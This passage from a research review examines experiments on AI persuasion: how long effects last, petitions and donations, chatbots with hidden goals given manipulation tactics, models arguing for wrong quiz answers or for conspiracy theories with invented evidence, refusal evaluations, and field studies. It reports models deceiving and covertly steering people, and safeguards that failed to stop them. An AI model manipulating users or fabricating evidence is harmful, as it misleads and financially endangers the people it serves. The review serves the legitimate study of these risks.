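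Shorter follow-ups found that more of the effect remained. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 British project retained between 36% and 42% of the initial effect, and Vargiu and Nai report that about a third remained in the election experiments. If an effect faded at a constant rate and 40% of it remained after one month, only 0.01% would remain after ten. Roughly 14% remained in the longer follow-up, which suggests that most of the change disappears early and a small part lasts, although the figures come from different models and topics.

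This persistence makes it less likely that participants were only telling researchers what they wanted to hear. It also counts somewhat against the idea that the AI overwhelmed people with text they never thought about, since attitudes formed that way should fade sooner. The AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders did. The researchers had preregistered the experiments but not this follow-up, though people came back at similar rates whether they had talked to a person or an AI.

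How much it protects someone that persuasion fades depends on what she does before it fades. A voter persuaded in March may have changed her mind back by an election in November, but a woman who buys a five-year bond on the afternoon of the conversation has committed her savings even if her enthusiasm is gone within a month.

### From opinions to signatures and donations

The fourth experiment in the contest with human persuaders measured charitable donations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from Appco UK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Each participant talked to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The researchers instructed the AI to explain what individual donations achieve.

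Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation from a £1 bonus by 6.6p, and the AI raised it by 21.3p. The AI persuaded somewhat more people to give, but mainly it persuaded donors to give more. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and detected no effect of the earlier conversations with either the canvassers or the AI.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used two experiments with 14,779 British adults to test whether what changes opinions most also changes behaviour most. Models including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as having signed, participants had to go to another website and enter their name and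 email address. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Supplying information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points. A strategy that let the model combine all the others raised the rate most, by 23.7 points.

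These correlations are less decisive than they look. By the standard formula, a correlation of 0.18 across eight strategies has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.60 to 0.79, so a fairly strong link remains possible. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they won, which makes any link harder to detect. Another finding gives more support to the distinction between changing opinions and changing behaviour. The conversations changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the petition, but changed behaviour mostly among people who already had.

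This limits how far the results of the contest over policies apply to the woman and her savings. If she already likes the idea of the bond, a conversation that barely changes her opinion might still make her act.

### A paid and attentive quarter of an hour

Participants in all these experiments had volunteered, usually for pay, and had set aside time for the task. In the 2025 British project, pay alone did not keep people talking, since they could collect their fee after two exchanges but continued for seven on average. Still, they were taking part in a study without everyday distractions, and people who would never sign up may react differently. Hölbling and colleagues note that nearly all the evidence they reviewed came from Western online panels, and that most participants were American.

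The format of the contest also favored the AI. The human persuaders had to type, could not paste in prepared text, and could not start writing until the other person had replied. Face to face, a canvasser could speak much faster than she types and respond to a listener's expression. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues add that experienced salespeople or negotiators might do better than the groups they tested, and that their persuaders were all strangers to the people they talked to. These persuaders lacked the years of trust that a brother advising against the bond would have.

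The AI also led in participants' first session, before they had any practice at the task, which is the most relevant result for first encounters. But many participants had probably talked to a chatbot before the study. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a machine, so the results don't show how people react when they know they are. In the election experiments, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and it still shifted their opinions, according to Nature Asia (2025).

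## Laboratory tests of manipulation and falsehood

In the experiments on political persuasion, models argued mostly by giving information. Other researchers have told models to manipulate people, given them hidden aims, or had them argue for false claims.

### Ten thousand people and a hidden goal

Akbulut and colleagues ran the largest of these tests on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Their nine studies included 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and covered public policy, investment and health. Everyone first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to talk to a manipulative model, talk to a model with only a hidden goal, or read cards.

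The researchers gave the manipulative model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and told it to use particular manipulative tactics. They gave the hidden-goal model no such tactics and told it not to invent information or deceive anyone. People in the control group turned over six on-screen cards with arguments slanted towards one side.

In the investment studies, people divided an imaginary sum (£1,000 in Britain) between a steady fund and a risky one. Of all these experiments, this is the closest to the woman's decision about her savings bond. In the health studies, people chose between two invented supplements, one more effective but with a greater risk of side effects.

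The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already leaned towards the favoured side moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. They counted a belief as flipped if someone who started on the other side crossed the midpoint. They then gave people one chance to act on their views and another to commit some of their bonus money. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts, and an asterisk marks a significant difference from the cards.

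| Subject | Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Strengthened belief | 47% | 55%* | 56%* |
| | Flipped belief | 31% | 46%* | 49%* |
| | Agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39%* | 40%* |
| | Gave bonus money to a campaign | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Investment | Strengthened belief | 17% | 42%* | 49%* |
| | Flipped belief | 35% | 62%* | 65%* |
| | Asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
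| | Staked a bonus on their allocation | 52% | 60%* | 62%* |
| Health | Strengthened belief | 58% | 50%* | 59% |
| | Flipped belief | 46% | 41% | 55%* |
| | Asked to see an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| | Gave up bonus money for a trial pack | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios, which can make the effects look larger than percentages do. In the investment studies, 327 people flipped and 175 did not with the manipulative model, compared with 153 and 282 with the cards, which gives an odds ratio of 3.4. The share of people who flipped was a little less than twice as high with the model (65%) as with the cards (35%).

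The model's advantage over the cards was largest for investments and smallest for health. This may be partly because the health cards, which looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements, changed more minds than the investment cards, which summarised analysts' opinions. People also found the model less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious.

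The conversations significantly changed what people did with money only in the investment studies. In those studies, each person staked a small bonus on an allocation they had chosen themselves, so some of the increase could reflect confidence gained from discussing the funds.

Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the British and American groups differed significantly from each other in 5 of 12. Because these comparisons combine people who talked to the model with people who read the cards, they show that some populations change their minds or commit money more readily in such a study, but not that AI manipulation works better on them.

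### Why more tactics did not mean more persuasion

In the public policy studies, another model checked every reply for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the model with only a hidden goal. But the outcomes barely differed. With the model told to manipulate, 56% of people strengthened their belief and 49% flipped, compared with 55% and 46% with the other model.

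Some of the tactics may backfire. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged an outside group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These correlations are weak evidence of cause, since the model might have appealed to guilt because the person was already resisting. Both versions of the model also made ordinary arguments throughout, and people may have changed their minds mostly because of those.

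Errors in counting the tactics could also hide a link. The judging model labeled about 95% of clear examples correctly, but only 57% of a set of difficult ones. On the difficult set, experts' labels agreed with the model's only slightly better than chance.

The results also do not prove that manipulative tactics are useless. By a standard calculation, the manipulative model's advantage in strengthening beliefs about policy could be anywhere from −4 to 6 percentage points. The manipulative model also did significantly better than the hidden-goal model at strengthening beliefs about investments, and at strengthening and flipping beliefs about health. Akbulut and colleagues did not count tactics in the investment and health conversations, so the claim that propensity does not predict efficacy is based mainly on the policy studies.

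Sabour and colleagues had found a similar pattern in their smaller experiment, in which strategies from the psychological literature added nothing to a hidden aim in emotional decisions. In their financial scenarios, participants chose among four products, one good and three harmful, before and after talking to an adviser. They switched to a harmful product in 61.4% of cases with the hidden aim alone, 59.6% with the strategies added and 28.3% with a neutral adviser. (The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures, 62.3% for the hidden aim and 35.8% for the neutral adviser.)

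The gap of roughly 30 points partly reflects how useful honest advice was. With the neutral adviser, people switched to the best product in 31.7% of cases, compared with about 5% with either manipulative adviser. The experiment had no group that went without advice, so it cannot separate the harm done by the manipulative advisers from the good done by the neutral one.

Most people didn't seem to realise they were being steered. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% of those whose adviser had only a hidden aim called the adviser helpful. About 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 29% when the adviser also used the strategies. These figures are rough because each group had only about 40 people, but they suggest that a manipulator who uses textbook strategies risks being recognised.

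### An adviser paid to be wrong half the time

Advice on a quiz is easier to grade than advice on an investment, because a quiz has right answers, while an investment can be bad for one person and good for another. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, had 888 people answer ten two-choice questions each, on trivia, illusions and forecasts, and paid them for correct answers. A fifth worked alone, and the rest exchanged messages with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

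For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders earned a bonus when the quiz taker picked the answer they were promoting. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that the partner's help "may or may not be helpful".

| Persuader | Correct when it argued for the right answer | Correct when it argued for the wrong answer |
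|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People followed Claude's advice more often than a human's, by 3.5 percentage points when the advice was right and 10.3 when it was wrong. Averaged over equal amounts of good and bad advice, people who talked to Claude got about 69% of their answers right, roughly the same as people who had no help.

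Claude's lead over the human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each further question. Most of the decline came from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After people had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it, they went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Resisting a human persuader in the same way made no significant difference.

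This is some of the most direct evidence about first encounters, because it suggests that an AI system's advantage is greatest before people have seen it fail. Those who caught Claude may have known more about the questions, but then human persuaders should also have found them harder to sway. In ordinary use, a person might ask many more than ten questions before seeing a mistake they could recognise.

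Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the human persuaders about 14. Claude also used more words expressing complete certainty, such as "totally", and persuaders who used more of these tended to be more successful. These words may not explain Claude's success, since another model, DeepSeek v3, used them even more often but was less persuasive. In a follow-up that added questions on finance and conspiracy theories, DeepSeek raised accuracy by 8.3 points when it was right and lowered it by 17.5 when it was wrong.

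### Talking people into conspiracy theories

Quiz takers had little reason to care whether an answer was true after they were paid, but conspiracy theories matter more to the people who half believe them. Thomas Costello and others had already shown that a chatbot could talk believers out of such theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could also talk people into them.

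In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers randomly assigned a model to argue for or against the theory. In all but the third experiment, they also allowed the model to invent evidence. A fact-checking model rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that researchers had trained to stop refusing harmful requests. It raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In the second experiment, the ordinary GPT-4o, with OpenAI's safeguards in place, had nearly the same effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. The safeguards made almost no difference because the model argued for the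 conspiracy in 97% of the conversations where it was asked to.

One participant began 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o agreed and gave fabricated evidence, and within a few messages the participant was writing about standing up to people in power. Their confidence rose to 99%. A second conversation, in which GPT-4o rebutted the false claims, brought it down to 10%.

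That participant moved further than most, but corrections worked well in general. In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving people 5.8 points less convinced than at the start. However, someone misled by a chatbot at home would rarely receive a correction like this one, which came immediately, followed an explicit warning that the AI had probably misled them, and answered that conversation's claims one by one.

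In the first two experiments, people rated the AI's arguments as stronger and more informative when it promoted a conspiracy theory than when it debunked one. Promoting a conspiracy theory also raised their trust in AI slightly more than debunking one did, although in the second experiment this difference could have been due to chance. Costello and colleagues suggest that a debunker has to contradict someone who finds the theory partly credible, while a promoter can agree with them. In one pooled analysis in the paper, the ratings were reversed, so this finding is less certain than the changes in belief.

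Across all four experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to sway in either direction, and frequent users of AI were harder to sway. This fits the quiz results and suggests that inexperience may leave people more open to influence. However, the experiments did not randomly assign how often people used AI, and they did not single out people who had never used a chatbot.

### What an instruction to be accurate changed

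In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to "always use accurate and truthful arguments". The fact-checking model rated 5.9% of its claims in support of conspiracies false, down from 22.8%. GPT-4o's effect when promoting conspiracies fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while its effect when debunking them stayed about the same, at 11.0 points.

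The instruction worked in two ways. In 14.8% of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to promote the theory, it did not try to, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When GPT-4o did argue for the theory, its effect was about 7.6 points, or 64% of the effect without the instruction. By this rough estimate, weaker arguments account for somewhat more than half of the lost effect and refusals for the rest.

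The comparison has some weaknesses. Costello and colleagues did not preregister this experiment separately, and its participants were about 11 years younger on average than those in the second. They also introduced the new instruction and withdrew permission to lie at the same time, so the result doesn't show how much each change contributed. The difference between promoting and debunking within the third experiment is more reliable because participants were randomly assigned to one or the other.

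A model that sticks to accurate claims can still mislead. In all three experiments with GPT-4o, most of the claims it made in support of conspiracy theories were accurate. Even in the most accurate quarter of those conversations, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. The model could mention suggestive facts and leave out the context, like the chatbot that never mentioned the savings bond's five-year lock. Checking the accuracy of each sentence would not expose the deception.

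In the fourth experiment, the researchers tested four newer models with their ordinary safeguards and again allowed them to invent evidence.

| Model, told to promote the conspiracy | Attempted it | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the conspiracy in most conversations despite its instructions, so a developer can build something like the accuracy instruction into a capable model. The other three models were more persuasive than GPT-4o. Among these three, Claude made the smallest share of false claims and raised belief the most, so more lying did not go with more persuasion.

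### How much of an advantage truth has

In the first two experiments, GPT-4o changed people's belief in conspiracies by an average of 12 to 14 points, whether it argued for or against them. Mercier's view that people are hard to fool suggests that true claims should be easier to argue for than false ones, but these averages offer little support for that.

In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a conspiracy moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it, a difference the averages don't show. People seem to have been more likely to change their minds a lot after hearing the truth, and a little after hearing a falsehood.

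Truth has a clearer advantage in the quiz when each effect is measured against the largest change possible. People working alone got 29.8% of answers wrong, and Claude's honest arguments cut that by 12.2 points, or about two-fifths. Its dishonest arguments cut the share of correct answers from 70.2% by 15.1 points, or about a fifth. Quiz takers often knew something about the answer already, whereas Costello and colleagues had chosen people who were unsure. Truth may therefore have an advantage mainly where listeners have some knowledge to test a claim against, although the two experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this.

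People were also more careful about what they would repeat. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation. After debunking, the share who would publish a post supporting the conspiracy fell by 23.9 percentage points. When the AI promoted the conspiracy, that share rose by less than 9 points with any model, and none of the increases was statistically significant. This is good news for public debate if people treat real posts the same way. This caution would not help someone making a private decision about her savings, because she doesn't have to defend that decision to anyone.

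### Whether models agree to make the attempt

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, uses its Attempt-to-Persuade Evaluation to test whether models are willing to argue for harmful things, since a model that refuses cannot persuade anyone of them. Researchers instruct a model to persuade a user of a given statement, and a second model judges whether it tried. The statements range from a harmless preference about desserts to support for terrorism. In August 2025, even the most cautious model they tested tried to persuade the user on about a quarter of clearly harmful topics. Models that would refuse a direct request to help commit a crime often agreed to persuade someone else to commit it.

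Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted to persuade on fewer than 10% of the clearly harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro did so on nearly all of them, up from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its rate fell to 75% when the researchers removed two sentences from the instructions, one describing the task as research and one urging the model to try as hard as it could. The rate was about 25% with a setting that made the model reason for longer before replying.

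Newer versions have since replaced these models, and the results varied so much between versions that they are little help in predicting how the next one will behave. Results for one kind of topic also do not hold for others. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused to argue for conspiracies, or for undermining human control of AI, only 15 to 20% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 rarely refused to promote conspiracies in the experiment by Costello and colleagues.

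The evaluation measures propensity, which a model can judge reasonably well. Costello and colleagues report that the model's verdicts matched human coders' 84% of the time, about as often as the coders matched one another. Judging whether an attempt would succeed is much harder, because success depends on a change in a person who isn't present. A judge that recognised manipulative tactics would probably have rated the manipulative Gemini as far more persuasive on public policy than the version with only a hidden goal, but human participants responded similarly to both.

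Replacing the listener with a model can also change how the persuader behaves. When Akbulut and colleagues had models play the participants, the judge found manipulative tactics in 64.5% of replies from the model told to manipulate, about twice the rate in conversations with people. The rate for the hidden-goal version also rose, from 8.8% to 22.3%. The simulated users evidently behaved differently from people. If the persuader, listener and judge were all trained on similar text, they may also make the same mistakes about what people find convincing.

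Human trials can be too small to give a clear result. According to Kowal and colleagues, Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro found that the model manipulated more readily than its predecessors but reported no evidence that it was more effective. The estimated odds of people changing their minds had roughly doubled, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out no change. Kowal and colleagues think the model probably was more effective, which is plausible, but the data don't establish it.

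### What researchers may not test

Researchers cannot ethically try to recruit people to terrorism, cheat them out of their savings, target them during a mental health crisis, or leave them believing a dangerous falsehood, even to test what a chatbot can do. The investment and health studies used invented funds and supplements. Sabour and colleagues used hypothetical choices and screened out people at risk of distress. Costello and colleagues asked for imaginary posts because they did not want participants to spread conspiracy theories online.

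These limits probably make the estimates too low for the people most at risk. The experiments exclude the people easiest to exploit and end before a relationship can develop. Consent also gives some protection, since participants in the conspiracy experiments had agreed in advance that what they read might not be accurate. Researchers must correct any falsehood before participants leave, so they cannot learn how long people would have believed it without the correction.

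The same limits could make the estimates too high for an ordinary person making an ordinary decision. Participants lose nothing by moving an imaginary £1,000 into a risky fund, and they have no prior experience of a fund that doesn't exist. In the studies by Akbulut and colleagues, participants could not leave the browser window to look anything up, partly because they would have discovered that the organisations were invented. Liu and colleagues also banned web searches. The woman with £5,000 has more to lose than any of these participants, and she can close the chat and phone the bank.

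## Field experiments and the search for effects in ordinary life

Most research on AI persuasion measures attitude change among people who have no choice about seeing the message, as Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*. In ordinary life, nobody pays people to read a chatbot's arguments to the end. Hölbling and colleagues call for more realistic experiments that follow people over time. In a field experiment, researchers still assign people to groups at random, but study them in everyday conditions. The result therefore depends on both how often people see persuasive messages and how those messages affect them.

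### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued in passing

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) describes a field experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. One group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

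| Form of persuasion | Effect on attitudes (standard deviations) | Equivalent on a two-option policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert arguments | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

If individual attitudes have a standard deviation of 25 points, as in the savings bond example, the covert arguments moved people by less than 1 point out of 100 and the open conversation moved them by 9. The 9-point shift is close to the effects in the British laboratory experiments, so these participants were not unusually hard to persuade.

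Chance could explain the whole covert effect. If the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison of final scores would have a margin of error of about 0.085 standard deviations. The true effect could then be zero or as high as 0.12, which is only a third of the open conversation's effect. Adjusting for people's initial views would narrow that range.

### Why it matters how often the subject came up

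Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and emails could go eight weeks without mentioning economic policy, and so never encounter a covert argument. The average effect therefore depends on both the share of people who raised the subject and how far the chatbot shifted the views of those who did.

The average effect, 0.034, is about 9% of the open conversation's 0.36. This could mean that about 9% of participants encountered covert arguments that worked as well as the open conversation, or that every participant encountered them and they were about a tenth as effective. If few people raised the subject, an operator could get a larger effect by having the chatbot raise it. If nearly everyone did, arguing in passing is a weak method and more of it might add little.

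The design allows these to be separated fairly. A participant's first mention of the policy comes before any covert argument, so the random assignment cannot have influenced it. Among participants who mentioned the policy, comparing those assigned the covert chatbot with those assigned the unmodified one would show how the arguments affected the people who encountered them.

The effect of the open conversation also had less time to fade than that of a covert argument in the first week, because the open conversation came at the end.

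Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots cannot force users into openly persuasive conversations. This seems right for the average voter. Survey experiments measure how a conversation affects people who have one, and applying that result to the whole public overstates the effect because most people will not. But the openly persuasive conversation in Kalla's experiment also confirms the laboratory result for people who do. His experiment covers only one policy and a chatbot that waited for an opportunity to persuade, so it cannot show what a more insistent chatbot would achieve.

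The savings bond case falls between his groups. The woman raises the subject herself and the whole conversation is about it, as in the open conversation, but she doesn't know that the chatbot is meant to sell her something. The laboratory experiments with hidden aims are a better guide to her case than the average for the covert group.

The result bears on the idea in *Risks from AI persuasion* that influence would come mainly from sustained contact. Eight weeks is fairly sustained, and the covert arguments had little cumulative effect. But Kalla tested repeated argument, whereas the essay imagined a companion that had more time and that its user first came to trust and rely on.

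### A covert experiment on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and can award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. In 2025 it emerged that researchers at the University of Zurich had been running accounts there that posted AI-generated comments without saying so. They described the project, which also concerned personalisation, in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI's quiet power to persuade* (Gülen, 2025) reports that the AI comments were better than human ones at changing minds.

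The forum's users had not agreed to take part and did not know that they were debating with software. According to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the comments, an ethical backlash halted the experiment. Reddit then allowed the forum's moderators to release an archive of the accounts' comments. The abstract, whose authors have not publicly identified themselves, circulated through Retraction Watch, a website that reports on withdrawn and disputed research.

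An anonymous summary of a few pages is weak evidence, because readers have no full account of the methods and no one to question about them. The archive shows which tactics the accounts used, but not what the people they argued with would have thought without those arguments.

Even a properly published result would need careful reading. People who post on r/ChangeMyView have asked to be argued with. A delta is partly a courtesy, and it doesn't record how far someone's view moved or whether it moved back the next day. Ordinary commenters are also a poor control group, because many of them write only a line or two, while software can write a full reply to every post. If an AI account invents a relevant personal history, that history may be why it persuades people, and the result would then reflect the deception rather than the quality of the reasoning.

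### Tadepalli's search for effects in the world

Any political campaign or intelligence agency can now use models that outperform expert human persuaders in experiments. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if those results carried over to ordinary life, someone should have noticed by now. He looked for signs of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections of November 2026, in foreign influence operations and on social media, and found almost none.

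Campaigns and their allies spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the midterms. More than 90% of that supported Republicans, many of whom lost, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). Tadepalli adds that if the advertisements had won people over late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

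This part of his evidence is the weakest. The failure of advertisements made with AI is little evidence about conversation, because a picture or video can't answer a viewer's objections as a chatbot does. Some of the advertisements were also deliberately absurd, including one that showed a Michigan candidate and his allies inside a Trojan horse, dressed as ancient Greeks and plotting to take over the state. A Texan programmer told NHPR that he remembered thinking such advertisements were obviously fake, but could not recall what was in them. The election results also can't show what effect the advertisements had, because Republicans might have lost by more without them.

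Campaigns also used chatbots to canvass voters by text message, which is much closer to the experiments. Tadepalli cites one campaign in which 1.7% of targeted voters responded, and 10 to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. The low response rate supports his case. The share who stayed for an hour is weaker support, because a typical conversation in the contest with debaters lasted 14 minutes. Some voters who stopped within the hour may still have been exposed to as much argument as a laboratory participant.

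These chatbots also had less information to draw on than the ones in experiments. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* explains that campaigns usually supply the material they want the chatbot to use, to keep it from straying. The founder of Convos.ai, one chatbot supplier, said that its chatbot would discuss nothing else. This probably reduces false claims, but it may also limit the facts that seem to make models persuasive.

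Foreign governments have fewer scruples, but their influence operations have done no better. Tadepalli points to OpenAI's first report on groups that used ChatGPT for covert influence. None of the five operations it covered scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such a campaign spreads, and many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts. The report dates from 2024, before the models that beat the debaters, but newer evidence agrees with it. The analysis firm Graphika found that three China-linked groups of accounts active before the midterms got most of their attention from within their own circles, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*.

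Tadepalli thinks the experiments make persuasion easy because participants volunteer their attention, whereas a canvasser has to keep people from shutting the door. Participants also may not hold their views very strongly, and by default they treat the AI as a trusted source.

### The price of attention

Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, makes a similar case in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. He accepts the laboratory results but argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention. He expects this and other bottlenecks to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, whether its purpose is good or bad.

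Simon cites an estimate from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) that chatbots would cost a campaign $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A model can write an argument for almost nothing, but the saving is only a quarter to a half because the estimate includes the cost of reaching people.

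A simple calculation shows how attention limits the overall effect:

average effect = share reached × share of those who engage × effect per conversation.

Suppose a campaign wants to change opinion among a million voters. Its texts reach 60% of them, 1.7% of those reply, and each conversation moves the voter by 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Averaged over all million voters, the effect is 0.6 × 0.017 × 10, or about 0.1 points. The table compares this with three other cases. The figures for use outside the laboratory are invented, except for the 1.7% and the rough size of the effect per conversation.

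| Case | Reached | Engage | Effect per conversation | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiment | 100% | 100% | 10 points | 10 points |
| Campaign texts | 60% | 1.7% | 10 points | 0.1 points |
| Popular chatbot that argues when politics comes up | 40% | 20% | 10 points | 0.8 points |
| Bank's chatbot that argues for a savings bond | 5% | 90% | 10 points | 0.45 points |

The response rate in the second row is not unusual. CBS News reports that another firm, Vector Political, sent over 3 million texts and had over 35,000 conversations, or roughly one for every 86 texts. The calculation may still overstate the campaign's effect, because people who reply to a political text may already support the candidate. It also ignores how the effect fades over time. If about 40% of the effect lasted a month, as in the 2025 British project, 0.04 points would remain.

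The average in the last row is small only because it covers all the bank's customers, most of whom never open the chat. A customer who does ask about savings gets the full effect. The main limit on Simon's argument, as it applies to first encounters, is that scarce attention protects people only from messages they didn't ask for. A person who opens a chatbot for advice is already giving it her attention, so it doesn't have to compete for it.

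### How much a missing effect can rule out

A real effect can be too small to detect in an election. In the campaign above, 10,200 people would have a conversation. If each conversation worked as well as Kalla's open one, the number choosing the campaign's side on a two-option question would rise by about 2,100, or 0.2% of the million. Polls that miss by four points could not detect a change that small. Tadepalli's evidence from the midterms therefore counts against a large effect on the electorate, but not against a small one that could decide a very close race.

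Some attempts may also have escaped notice. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told CNA that the authorities may have stopped some foreign operations without announcing it and may discover others much later, and that the people targeted have reasons to keep quiet. This is true, but it would be just as true if no operation had succeeded. An operation that persuaded millions of people would be harder to hide than one that persuaded a few hundred, so the lack of public cases is still evidence against operations on the larger scale.

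A better reply is that campaigns have only just started using AI. CNA reports that spending on AI-generated advertisements was about $50,000 in 2024. Katie Harbath, a consultant who has worked in Republican politics and at Facebook, told CBS News that campaigns seemed to be "still very much in the experimental stage" with chatbots. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, expects AI advertisements to match the quality of any earlier ones by 2028. Better-made advertisements would still have to get people's attention, though, and better production might not raise the share of people who answer a text from a stranger.

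The most popular chatbots may also have had little effect on votes because they rarely tell users how to vote. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit in the last days before the midterms, in which 160 American users put the same election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts, with the memory of earlier conversations switched on and off. Two AI judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers about how to vote. With memory on, answers leaned slightly further towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations.

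These preliminary results show a slight lean towards what users already think, which is the opposite of what Kalla's covert chatbot did. CITP Blog cites surveys in which between 8% and 40% of American adults had already used AI for election information, depending on how the question was asked. If a developer or operator decided to push those users towards one side, limited attention would protect them less than it protects people who receive campaign texts. Kalla's result suggests that arguing in passing would still have little effect, unless the average was low because the subject seldom came up.

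### Why fraud is a better place to look

Tadepalli limits his argument to politics and social media. Fraud needs a separate discussion because a fraudster can prosper while failing with nearly everyone.

Suppose a fraudster sends a million messages. One person in a hundred replies, and one in a hundred of those eventually hands over £5,000. A campaign that succeeded with only 0.01% of the people it contacted would have wasted its money, but the fraudster has taken £500,000 from 100 people.

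AI could make this fraud more profitable without being any more persuasive than a person. Answering the 10,000 people who reply, at half an hour each, would take 5,000 hours and cost £60,000 at £12 an hour. A language model could do the same work for far less and reply to everyone at once. The lower cost would also make it worthwhile to pursue people who are unlikely to pay, so the number of victims could grow even if the success rate fell.

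The victims also come only from the people who reply, and someone who answers an unexpected message about an investment is probably more trusting, lonelier or shorter of money than someone who deletes it. Average results from laboratory experiments are a poor guide to how these victims respond, because the experiments exclude many of the most vulnerable people.

Total losses to fraud can't show how much AI has contributed. Victims often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote the messages. Losses could also rise because criminals find new ways to move money, or because more victims report their losses. Even a reliable count of frauds that involved AI would include cases where a person could have written messages that worked just as well. A convincing estimate would have to compare the success of similar frauds with and without a model, perhaps using message records that investigators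 seize.

### Small averages and serious harm to a few

The same arithmetic applies to any rare harm. Suppose a chatbot with a million users persuades 100 of them to make a ruinous decision, moving each by 80 points on a 100-point scale, and has no effect on anyone else. The average effect is 0.008 points, far too small for any of the experiments to detect.

Most experiments of ordinary size would not include even one such person. If Kalla's groups were equal, each had about 1,053 people. At a rate of one in 10,000, the chance that a group that size contains at least one case is

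1 − 0.9999^1,053 ≈ 10%.

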